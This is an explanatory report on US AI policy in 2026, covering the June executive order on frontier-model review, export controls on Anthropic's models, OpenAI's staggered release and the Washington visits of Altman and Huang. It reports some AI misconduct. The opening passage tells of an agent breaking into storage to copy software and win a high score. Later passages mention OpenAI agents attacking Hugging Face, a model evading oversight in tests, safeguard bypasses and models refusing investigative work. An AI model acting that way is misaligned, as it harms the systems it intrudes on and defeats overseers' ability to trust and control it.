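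OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, so the company has to undo some of what its models learned. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI now wants to reward agents for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely, and is training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

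In the safety document released with Astra, OpenAI described the model as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend. But the company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this decline in monitorability serious. That is a problem for a plan that relies heavily on reading what models write as they work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, possibly by making the models write out more of their reasoning.

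## What did Trump's executive order ask of AI companies by 1 August?

The order set no deadline for AI companies. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026 and gave federal agencies 60 days, until Saturday 1 August, to design a review of powerful new models that would be voluntary for companies. Companies still cared about the result because, in the weeks after the signing, the government had forced Anthropic to take two models offline and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back.

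### What section 3 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) fills barely three pages in the Federal Register, and much of it is about defending the government's own computers. Section 3 matters most to AI developers.

The order tells agencies to build a classified set of tests that measure how good an AI model is at hacking, and to set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a *covered frontier model*. Because only hacking ability counts, a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

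The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models do. The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director at the White House and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but does not need their agreement.

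This was an unusual choice because the Commerce Department already had a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that tested leading models with the developers' consent. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and the public can't comment on them as it usually could on a federal standard. Secrecy has a decent justification, since developers could train their models to a published test, but it leaves a great deal to one official's judgement.

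The agencies must also design the voluntary process, here called the *review framework*. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets during that time, and the two choose the partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as banks and utilities use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before everyone else has it. Anthropic did much the same in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

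The order's 30 days come before a covered frontier model is released to partners, which is an earlier step than public release. Many reports got this slightly wrong. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, described a review of up to a month before public release. Just Security, a website on national security law, called the common version mistaken and noted that the partners might keep their privileged access indefinitely. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days for a covered model, and the order sets no limit on that wait.

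Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models.

### Who had to do what by 1 August

The 1 August deadline applied to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They were supposed to have the classified tests and the review framework ready by then, and had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department.

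The order required agencies, not companies, to produce the framework by 1 August. Some accounts of the July meetings wrongly described the date as a deadline for companies to submit their models or propose a plan for reviewing them. The confusion about a plan probably comes from the order's instruction to design the framework "with AI developers". Companies did comment on a draft.

Looser versions of the mistake had appeared earlier, including one in June. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that Altman had described compliance with the executive order as the quickest way to a wide release. OpenAI's own announcement did not mention compliance and presented the limited release as a response to a government request. The framework did not exist then, so there was nothing to comply with.

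### An imaginary model goes through the process

Suppose a developer has a model called Kestrel and wants to give it to a few banks and power companies on 1 October. If the agencies built exactly what the order describes, the process might go like this:

- 10 August: Kestrel is still in development. The developer asks whether it is likely to qualify as a covered frontier model, and officials run the classified tests.
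- 28 August: The NSA director consults the other officials and decides that Kestrel qualifies. The officials tell the developer how it scored, if they think that appropriate.
- 1 September: The 30 days begin. The government gets access to Kestrel, under an agreement on confidentiality and intellectual property.
- 2 to 30 September: Officials examine Kestrel. They and the developer settle which banks and power companies will get it.
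- 1 October: Those partners receive Kestrel and start looking for flaws in their own systems.
- From then on: The developer releases Kestrel to the public whenever it chooses.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they are the only period the order sets. The NSA has no deadline for deciding whether Kestrel qualifies. If the decision took until 20 September, the developer would have to postpone the release or cut the government's access to about ten days. Officials also cannot veto a release. If they found something alarming in mid-September, the order would only let them raise it with the developer.

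The developer could refuse at any point, or never contact the government, and still release Kestrel on 1 October without violating the order.

This process would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It covers models that a company plans to release, and OpenAI never planned to release the internal research model. The government did test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but the order does not cover a company's tests of its own models.

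Section 4 of the order is more relevant to what happened in July. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to get into computers illegally, and specifically mentions using AI agents to access data unlawfully. The section creates no new crime, and the main federal hacking statute mostly punishes intentional access, so it is hard to apply to a company whose agents did something nobody had told them to do.

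### The order that Trump would not sign in May

Planning for the order began after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The model's ability to find flaws in the world's software alarmed officials so much that Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, called in the heads of Wall Street's banks to warn them. Bessent's early involvement may explain why the order gives the Treasury a leading role, which puzzled some people in the industry.

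According to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, some officials wanted AI companies to submit their models for review. Officials disagreed for weeks about how strict the review should be and whether to make it mandatory.

On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, xAI head Elon Musk and former White House AI adviser David Sacks each spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's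 lead over China.

Politico published the draft the next day. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) quotes its main provisions, including government access for up to 90 days before release to trusted partners. Some coverage made this sound harsher than it was. SiliconANGLE (2026), for example, reported a review of "at least 90 days", although the draft set 90 days as the maximum.

A full 90-day review of one model could have lasted longer than the gap before the next. OpenAI released its first GPT-5.6 models to selected partners on 26 June and GPT-6 Astra 69 days later, on 3 September. Someone in the industry also told Axios of a worry that companies might be unable to share a model with allied governments, which run their own safety tests, while American officials had it.

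Trump signed the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The most important known change is the cut from 90 days to 30. The draft already included the clause against mandatory licensing, so the calls to Trump had delayed an order that was voluntary from the start.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the result. Warner did too, but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's rule requiring AI companies to give the government their safety test results.

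Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the order was a step in the right direction, but he worried about the NSA director's discretion. He told the Associated Press that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

### How the government took Anthropic's models offline

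Ten days later the government did act against Anthropic, though with a different power.

Export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad without a licence. American law can also treat it as an export when a foreigner inside the United States gets access to controlled technology. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive under these rules. The directive required it to cut off every foreign national, wherever they were, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days before. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everybody.

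The two models are the same underneath, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was meant for the general public. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of those safeguards, getting Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

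The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after almost three weeks.

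On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give government officials access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before any broad release, and to lend them staff and computing power for testing. It also agreed to join a clearinghouse for software flaws that the June executive order had required the Treasury to set up. Some of this goes further than the order, which doesn't cover testing safeguards. Anthropic might have offered much of it anyway, since it had worked with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years, but it had also just seen that the government could impose controls.

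None of this violated section 3's disclaimer of mandatory licences for AI models, which limits only what section 3 itself authorises. Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department could impose a licence requirement on two AI models ten days after the president signed the order.

### What the government asked of OpenAI

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when this happened. It had been discussing the release with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline, and officials had already seen a preview of the model's capabilities. The White House's cyber and science offices then asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

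Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June. One source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, in Tom's Hardware, reports more bluntly that Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model to the public without approval. Both accounts come from unnamed sources.

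OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. It gave the government the names of prospective customers, and the government gave its opinion of them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. It called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the review framework.

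CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that day OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. He did not describe them, according to Smillie (2026) in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*

The changes the government asked for may have concerned the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, states that Sol's protections block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. But OpenAI does not attribute that to the government, and it had already advertised stronger safeguards when the preview began. Nobody outside the talks can tell what the government asked for, or whether the changes made anyone safer.

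### Was the review really voluntary?

Critics saw the government's actions in June as a form of licensing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning its existing powers into "what is effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic of it, argued that the United States had been running an informal licensing system without consistent rules since Mythos. A company that lost out under such a system would have no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal.

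Even without threats, a framework can also become hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray expect that if most leading developers join, those that stay out will face informal pressure and damage to their reputations. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, adds that these companies might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, similarly warns against voluntary cooperation that turns into an unofficial system of government.

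The White House rejected all this. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June executive order, whose text supports the point because it doesn't require developers to do anything. Levi and colleagues find no penalty in it for developers that don't take part. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic.

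The official's reply is accurate about the order but gives a poor picture of a developer's position that summer. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick himself had announced on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His announcement came only a week before the White House denied that approvals existed. When Lutnick called Altman about GPT-5.6, Fable 5 was still offline. Altman was free to say no, but he had just seen Lutnick's department shut down a rival's best product on a Friday evening.

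The pressure came from the export controls, though, which the government would have had without any executive order. So a developer could resent how officials had behaved in June and still want the review framework finished, because a known procedure with a 30-day limit looked better than another phone call. Altman said on 9 July that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and in September he called the voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The order guaranteed none of those qualities. A company that found its review slow or unfair could not use the order to sue, because section 5 creates no rights enforceable against the government.

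## What did Altman discuss with senators and the White House?

Altman talked mostly about Astra, the family of models OpenAI planned to release next, and about how the government would test it. He said the Hugging Face breach came up only briefly with the senators. Two senators' offices confirmed meetings with him. Mark Warner's office said Warner would meet Altman too, but no later report appears to confirm whether he did.

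### The purpose of the trip

Chris Lehane had announced the visit on 21 July as a briefing on the new models. According to Claims Journal, he said Altman's meetings would partly cover how the models would affect work. Altman also planned to meet economists that week, so work was probably a real part of the agenda.

Lehane argued for involving officials early on security grounds. China's Kimi K3 had just appeared, and he said the United States needed a reliable process for releasing its own leading models so that cybersecurity specialists at home and in allied countries could use them. The June executive order gives trusted partners early access for similar reasons. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this argument because it has a new model to sell.

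The breach affected the questions Altman could expect more than his planned message. On 23 July a White House official said that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). House members had already proposed two bills in response. Politico expected Altman to face questions about the breach, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI's Altman To Meet With WH Officials* (2026).

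Altman still seems to have kept to his original agenda. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), published after the trip, reports that his main topic with the White House and the rest of the administration was a preview of Astra. Axios does not name a source for this, and OpenAI had good reason to play down the breach, but the report matches what Lehane had announced a week earlier.

On 28 July, the eve of Altman's meetings, OpenAI corrected its description of the model that had attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) had predicted on 26 July, in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*, that Altman would promote that model, and some people in Washington may have expected the same. This was a reasonable guess until the correction.

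### Whom he met

Altman's meetings with Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno are the best documented, because Rozen confirmed them with the senators' spokespeople the same day. Only The American Bazaar also lists a meeting with Jon Husted, and it cites nobody from his office.

It is unclear whether Altman met Warner. On Monday 27 July, Warner's spokesperson said that both Altman and Huang would meet him that week, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Sam Altman, Nvidia's Huang to meet with Senate Intelligence*. On Wednesday, when Altman was already on Capitol Hill, Warner's office still described their meeting as upcoming. Warner told the press about his conversation with Huang but seems not to have described one with Altman. Al Jazeera's *White House to meet AI firms on advanced model safety*, which recounted the visit in early August, mentions only Moreno and Warnock by name. The meeting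 may still have happened, since many senators' meetings go unreported, but the evidence supports only a plan to meet, and there is no public record of what either man said.

Altman told reporters that he would see Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, that week, according to CNBC reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*. He went to the White House, so he may well have met her, but no report confirms that they met.

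Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* cited one unnamed person as saying that Altman planned to meet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. PYMNTS's *OpenAI, Trump Administration Discuss Voluntary AI Safety Testing* (2026) later reported, second-hand from Reuters, that both meetings had taken place. Le360's *White House to hold AI safety talks*, which also cites Reuters, mentions only "White House officials", a phrase that may not cover Bessent and Lutnick because they run their own departments. PYMNTS may be right, or it may have reported planned meetings as completed ones.

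| Person | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Raphael Warnock | Confirmed | His spokesperson, 29 July |
| Sen. Bernie Moreno | Confirmed | His spokesperson, 29 July |
| Sen. Jon Husted | Unconfirmed | The American Bazaar only |
| Sen. Mark Warner | Expected | His spokesperson, 27 and 29 July |
| Susie Wiles | Expected | Altman's own statement to reporters |
| Scott Bessent | Probable | An unnamed source beforehand, a second-hand report afterwards |
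| Howard Lutnick | Probable | An unnamed source beforehand, a second-hand report afterwards |

### What Altman told reporters

The senators' offices confirmed the meetings but did not describe them, so the best available account is what Altman told reporters on 29 July. He said that he and the senators had discussed the hack "a little bit" and that it was not the focus. He added, "We've been engaged in a lot of meetings about what's happening there," but did not say who had attended those other meetings. They may have been inside OpenAI, with the companies its agents had attacked, or with officials.

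Altman told the senators more about the new model and, in his words, "what it's going to take for America to remain excited about AI". He would not tell reporters what the model could do. They asked if or when OpenAI would release it, and he replied, "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about."

This sounds evasive but was probably true, because the breach had already slowed work on Astra. The second half of the answer is more revealing, because the executive order left release decisions to the companies, yet Altman told reporters he had come to Washington partly to discuss OpenAI's releases.

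Altman said he was "certainly" in favour of guardrails for AI and cybersecurity, but that he had not discussed specific legislative proposals with the senators. His answer did not commit OpenAI to supporting any particular law, since "guardrails" could include a requirement that companies keep their test environments sealed or a power for officials to switch off a model.

Altman thought it important that the federal government be able to test frontier models with new levels of capability, but he did not commit to supporting mandatory vetting. He endorsed only the ability to test models, not a right to demand them or a power to stop their release. According to The News International, he also said he had seen plans for the government's own voluntary tests, but he would not describe them.

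Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) goes much further, reporting that he backed legislation "to slow AI development" and that OpenAI "changed tack" after its agents went rogue. The account that PYMNTS relays from Bloomberg doesn't go that far, since a security law need not slow anyone down. The difference may come from a petition that Altman also raised that day, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had just signed it, asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if the technology began to advance beyond human control. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition.

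Altman supported having the means to slow AI development later, which is different from supporting a law to slow it now. "Changed tack" overstates the shift, because OpenAI had been asking for federal legislation since before the breach. The biggest departure from the company's usual lobbying was Altman's interest in a way to slow development.

### What he took to the White House

Constantin, drawing on an earlier Axios report, expected Altman to press the administration to approve the new model quickly. The planned preview covered original scientific research and "teams of agentic AI", OpenAI's term for groups of agents that divide up a task. It also covered the model's safety record, which included repeated attempts to get around its own safeguards.

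OpenAI had a scientific result from May to show. One of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a flat plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model constructed an infinite family of arrangements with substantially more such pairs. On 1 August, just after Altman's visit, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced advances on ten more major open problems, in fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography. Officials may have heard about some of these before the announcement.

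Teams of agents were harder to sell so soon after a group of agents attacked Hugging Face. Coordinating well makes a model more useful to customers but also harder to contain in a sandbox.

Altman also talked to the White House about building the tools that the petition called for, according to Axios. He wanted the government to hold the tools and decide when to use them, so that the decision would be democratic rather than made by a single company. There is a good argument for this, since a government could make several developers slow down together, while a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. OpenAI gave up little by taking this position, because nobody had built the tools and Altman was not yet asking anyone to use them. However, OpenAI did slow its own work on Astra in August without waiting for them.

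Trump had not settled on a position. He told reporters that week, "We're looking at controls," but said he did not want to restrict developers from building new models, according to The American Bazaar. Altman's requests were compatible with both statements. He wanted the government to know more and be able to act in an emergency, but OpenAI would ordinarily still decide whether to release a model.

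### One federal law, or many similar state laws

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI had proposed in its policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that civilian agencies oversee the safety of frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the job to go to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, instead of the NSA, which Trump's order had chosen. OpenAI later commented on a draft framework built around the NSA.

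OpenAI had been firmer about approvals for AI models. Before Altman visited Congress on 3 June, ARY News reported in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* that he would ask lawmakers not to make them mandatory. OpenAI wanted the Commerce Department to expand its testing and hire scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and other subjects. Stanciuc summarises this position as asking the government to build the capacity to evaluate models without gaining the authority to block them.

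Eight weeks later, after a serious breach, Altman declined to take a position on mandatory vetting. That may have been a slight softening, or just tact in front of reporters, but the substance of his view had hardly changed.

The case for OpenAI's position is that good testing needs staff and expertise, which a legal mandate doesn't supply, and that slow approvals could keep useful models from the people who defend computer networks. The weakness is that after a bad test result, officials would have to persuade the developer to hold the model back just when it had most to gain from releasing it. Export controls like those on Anthropic's models are a crude substitute for a legal power designed to block releases, and OpenAI also disliked that kind of improvisation.

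Lehane told reporters the week before the visit that OpenAI still believed in a national standard "that gets passed through the legislative process", Semafor reported. If Congress did nothing, OpenAI planned to work with individual states to pass laws that mirrored one another until they added up to something like a national rule, an approach Lehane called "reverse federalism". It had begun by backing a proposal in Massachusetts, which Anthropic also supported, that would make the biggest AI developers do more to identify catastrophic risks.

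This approach is sensible for OpenAI, which sells the same model everywhere and would rather comply with one set of duties than with fifty. A few large states can set the terms for the rest if the others copy their laws. Critics could object that by helping to choose the first law, OpenAI also influences how strict the copies are. The plan also depends on states copying the law without changing it, and legislatures tend to amend bills.

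State laws could not solve the problem that had brought Altman to Washington, however. Massachusetts can require a developer to document its risks, but it has no authority over export controls or the NSA's classified tests. For those, OpenAI needed the administration in the short term and Congress in the long term. Its interest in Congress continued after the visit. In mid-September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks on AI in the Senate Commerce Committee, though supporting talks is a weaker commitment than supporting a bill.

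### A sales visit or a briefing

A less charitable reading is that Altman was preparing Washington for a product launch. The American Bazaar described the visit as an effort to preview OpenAI's next model before a possible release and to reassure Washington that the company took security seriously. Stanciuc was more critical, calling an escaped agent "an awkward exhibit" for a company that wanted lighter regulation.

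OpenAI's financial interests give this reading some support. Reuters reported in June, in a story that ARY News carried, that OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a stock market listing. Reuters also noted in the story that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed the release of new models. A chief executive in that position has an obvious reason to reassure officials before they write the rules, and to spend as little of the meeting as possible on the breach.

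Lehane replied, in effect, that the officials needed the briefing. They were days from finishing a review process for models they had not seen, and the companies that made those models knew the most about them. An official who had seen only GPT-5.6 might set a threshold that Astra would make obsolete within weeks. On 4 August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats pressed the administration about its "opaque" standards for judging a model's risk to national security, according to his office (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). OpenAI had been making the same complaint, more politely, since June.

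Both readings are probably right. Officials needed to know what was coming, and OpenAI wanted them to hear it from Altman. But a preview is a poor way to learn about a model's dangers, because the company chooses what to show. The senators had no technical staff testing Astra, so they were in a weaker position than the administration, which could run its own tests and later did so under the voluntary review.

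The relationship with the administration did not suffer. On 2 September, the day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Lutnick interviewed Altman at a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in North Carolina, Axios reported. Altman argued that closer engagement with governments would matter more as AI became more capable.

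## What did Huang discuss with Warner?

Huang and Warner talked mainly about open-weight models, which Huang did not want Washington to restrict. Neither man mentioned OpenAI's breach in the remarks reporters quoted, although Nvidia had cited it the day before as an argument for open weights. Warner called Huang's case compelling and doubted that anyone could now stop such models from spreading.

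### Huang's day in Washington

Comments from both Huang and Warner indicate that their private conversation was about open-weight AI models. Huang told reporters on 28 July, after seeing Warner and Adam Schiff, "We need open weight for security, we need open weight for safety," according to The Straits Times. Warner's comments were on the same subject, and the Washington Examiner also reported that the two had discussed open-source models. Nvidia's spokesperson said the trip was to support "American leadership in AI, including in open source".

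The subject of Huang's reported meeting with Lutnick is less clear. Lutnick's department was finishing the review framework, but it also controls which chips Nvidia may sell to China. The headline of Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets Lutnick amid China scrutiny* (2026) suggests they discussed chip sales, though they could easily have discussed the framework too.

Huang's other known appointments were with Republicans. Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who chairs the Commerce Committee, was due to see him that week, according to Ground News' *NVIDIA CEO to meet with Sen. Cruz on AI*. Huang also had a private dinner planned with Republican senators, which became public when Elizabeth Warren criticised it. Newsquawk's *The White House does not plan to publicly release its new framework*, a summary of Axios reporting, adds that Huang met President Trump that week and that Nvidia staff joined the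 administration's meetings about the framework. Open-source models came up in those meetings, but the sources would not elaborate.

### Did the breach come up?

Huang and Warner may have discussed the breach, but nobody has said so publicly. Before the meetings, Stanciuc had connected both executives' appointments with the breach, and Quartz (2026) said Huang would discuss open-weight models "beyond the security incident". But in comments Quartz took from CNBC, an Nvidia spokesperson mentioned only open-weight models and American leadership. Nvidia had no part in the breach, so it would have been odd to question Huang about it.

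Huang had a reason to raise the attack on Hugging Face himself. On 27 July, Nvidia had described it as "a clear reminder" that defenders need open models. Huang met Warner, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, the next day, and it would be a little surprising if he had left out his company's best example.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and put its weights online on 27 July. Chinese open-weight models were already popular because they were cheap, but they usually lagged behind the best American ones. With K3, an American company could download a model nearly as good as OpenAI's or Anthropic's best, run it on its own machines and stop paying either of them.

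By about 20 July, the press was reporting that the Trump administration had revived a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that officials would examine Chinese open-source models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction the companies behind them. He said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. But the administration was divided over open weights. David Sacks, who was among those who had spoken to Trump before Trump called off the May signing, publicly championed them.

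The alleged theft was by *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a closed model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model can gain some of the closed model's ability without the developer ever seeing the weights. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). A White House official said the model was Anthropic's Fable 5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

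If that is right, Moonshot worked fast. Export controls had kept Fable 5 offline for most of June, so the public had less than three weeks with it before K3 appeared. Moonshot could still have collected a great many answers in that time and added them late in training, but the timing suggests that much of K3's ability came from other sources, possibly including older American models.

In September, Lutnick still described Chinese models as imitators, but by then he treated this as a reason for confidence. "It's teacher-student," he said in Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026), arguing that the United States would stay ahead by continuing to define the frontier.

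Huang defended the Chinese models as well as open weights in general. On 21 July he told Axios (2026) that the models were "excellent" and that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them. He also dismissed the fear of Chinese backdoors (hidden ways into a system) as a misconception. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*, described him as urging Washington to embrace such models.

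### The letter and the alliance

The open letter of 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is three pages long and had 25 signatories when it came out. Some reports called it Huang's letter because his post drew so much attention to it, but Microsoft organised it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The original signatories included Dell, IBM, the data-analysis company Palantir, the security firm CrowdStrike and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Hugging Face signed too. The AI developers on the list, such as Meta and France's Mistral, already published model weights. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model.

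Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, although most of their models are closed. Microsoft's copy of the text, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Modal. OpenAI's agents had used an application belonging to one of Modal's customers as a base. Anthropic still had not signed.

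OpenAI gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing weights. Its president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese ones, according to Fortune (2026).

The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They never mentioned China or Moonshot, but they devoted a paragraph to defending distillation as a normal research technique. Distillation has little to do with whether a developer publishes its weights, so that paragraph reads like a reply to the accusations against Moonshot. The signatories accepted that unlawful copying of closed models was a real problem and wanted targeted legal remedies for it.

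On 27 July Nvidia published a second statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, launching a group that will find, fix and disclose software flaws with open tools. Nvidia offered models, data and research software for building agents that are easier to test and audit. SpaceXAI planned to publish the weights of its Grok models.

Many of the partners mainly buy AI. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* lists the bank Capital One and the delivery company DoorDash among those that joined at the start. Their membership makes it harder to dismiss the alliance as a group of hardware sellers, although joining doesn't appear to have committed them to much.

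| | Open letter, 24 July | Open Secure AI Alliance, 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Names at launch | 25 | 37 |
| Names later | More than 270 | More than 100 |
| Hugging Face | Signed at launch | Joined at launch |
| Microsoft | Signed at launch | Joined at launch |
| OpenAI | Signed within days | Not listed |
| Google | Signed within days | Not listed |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Not listed |

### The argument that open weights help defenders

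Huang said only a few sentences to reporters, so the two statements are the best guide to what he meant by "security" and "safety". Both assume that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders will need models of similar ability to find weaknesses, simulate attacks and respond to real ones. A closed model can fail defenders when they need it, because its developer decides what it may do and its safeguards may mistake someone studying an attack for someone planning one.

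A company that has just been hacked may also not want to send its logs, which can contain passwords and customer data, to somebody else's servers. An open-weight model can run on the company's own machines, and its staff can adapt it to the job.

Hugging Face had been in almost exactly this position in July, when commercial models refused to help with much of its investigation and it turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Nvidia used this as the main example in its 27 July statement. Huang did not mention it in the remarks reporters quoted, and the 24 July letter makes the general point without naming the incident.

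Nvidia overstated the example slightly. It wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 actions and "contain the intrusion", and Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reported that open models had managed to stop the attack. But according to Hugging Face, its staff used the model to investigate what the intruder had done, which is still valuable work.

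The example was also awkward for a campaign about American leadership, because GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* noted that neither Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, nor OpenAI had joined the alliance.

Closed developers can also help defenders by giving vetted organisations a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. But a company needs to be vetted before an attack for this to help. A small firm that has never thought about AI and security could download an open model on the afternoon it was attacked.

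### The argument about competition

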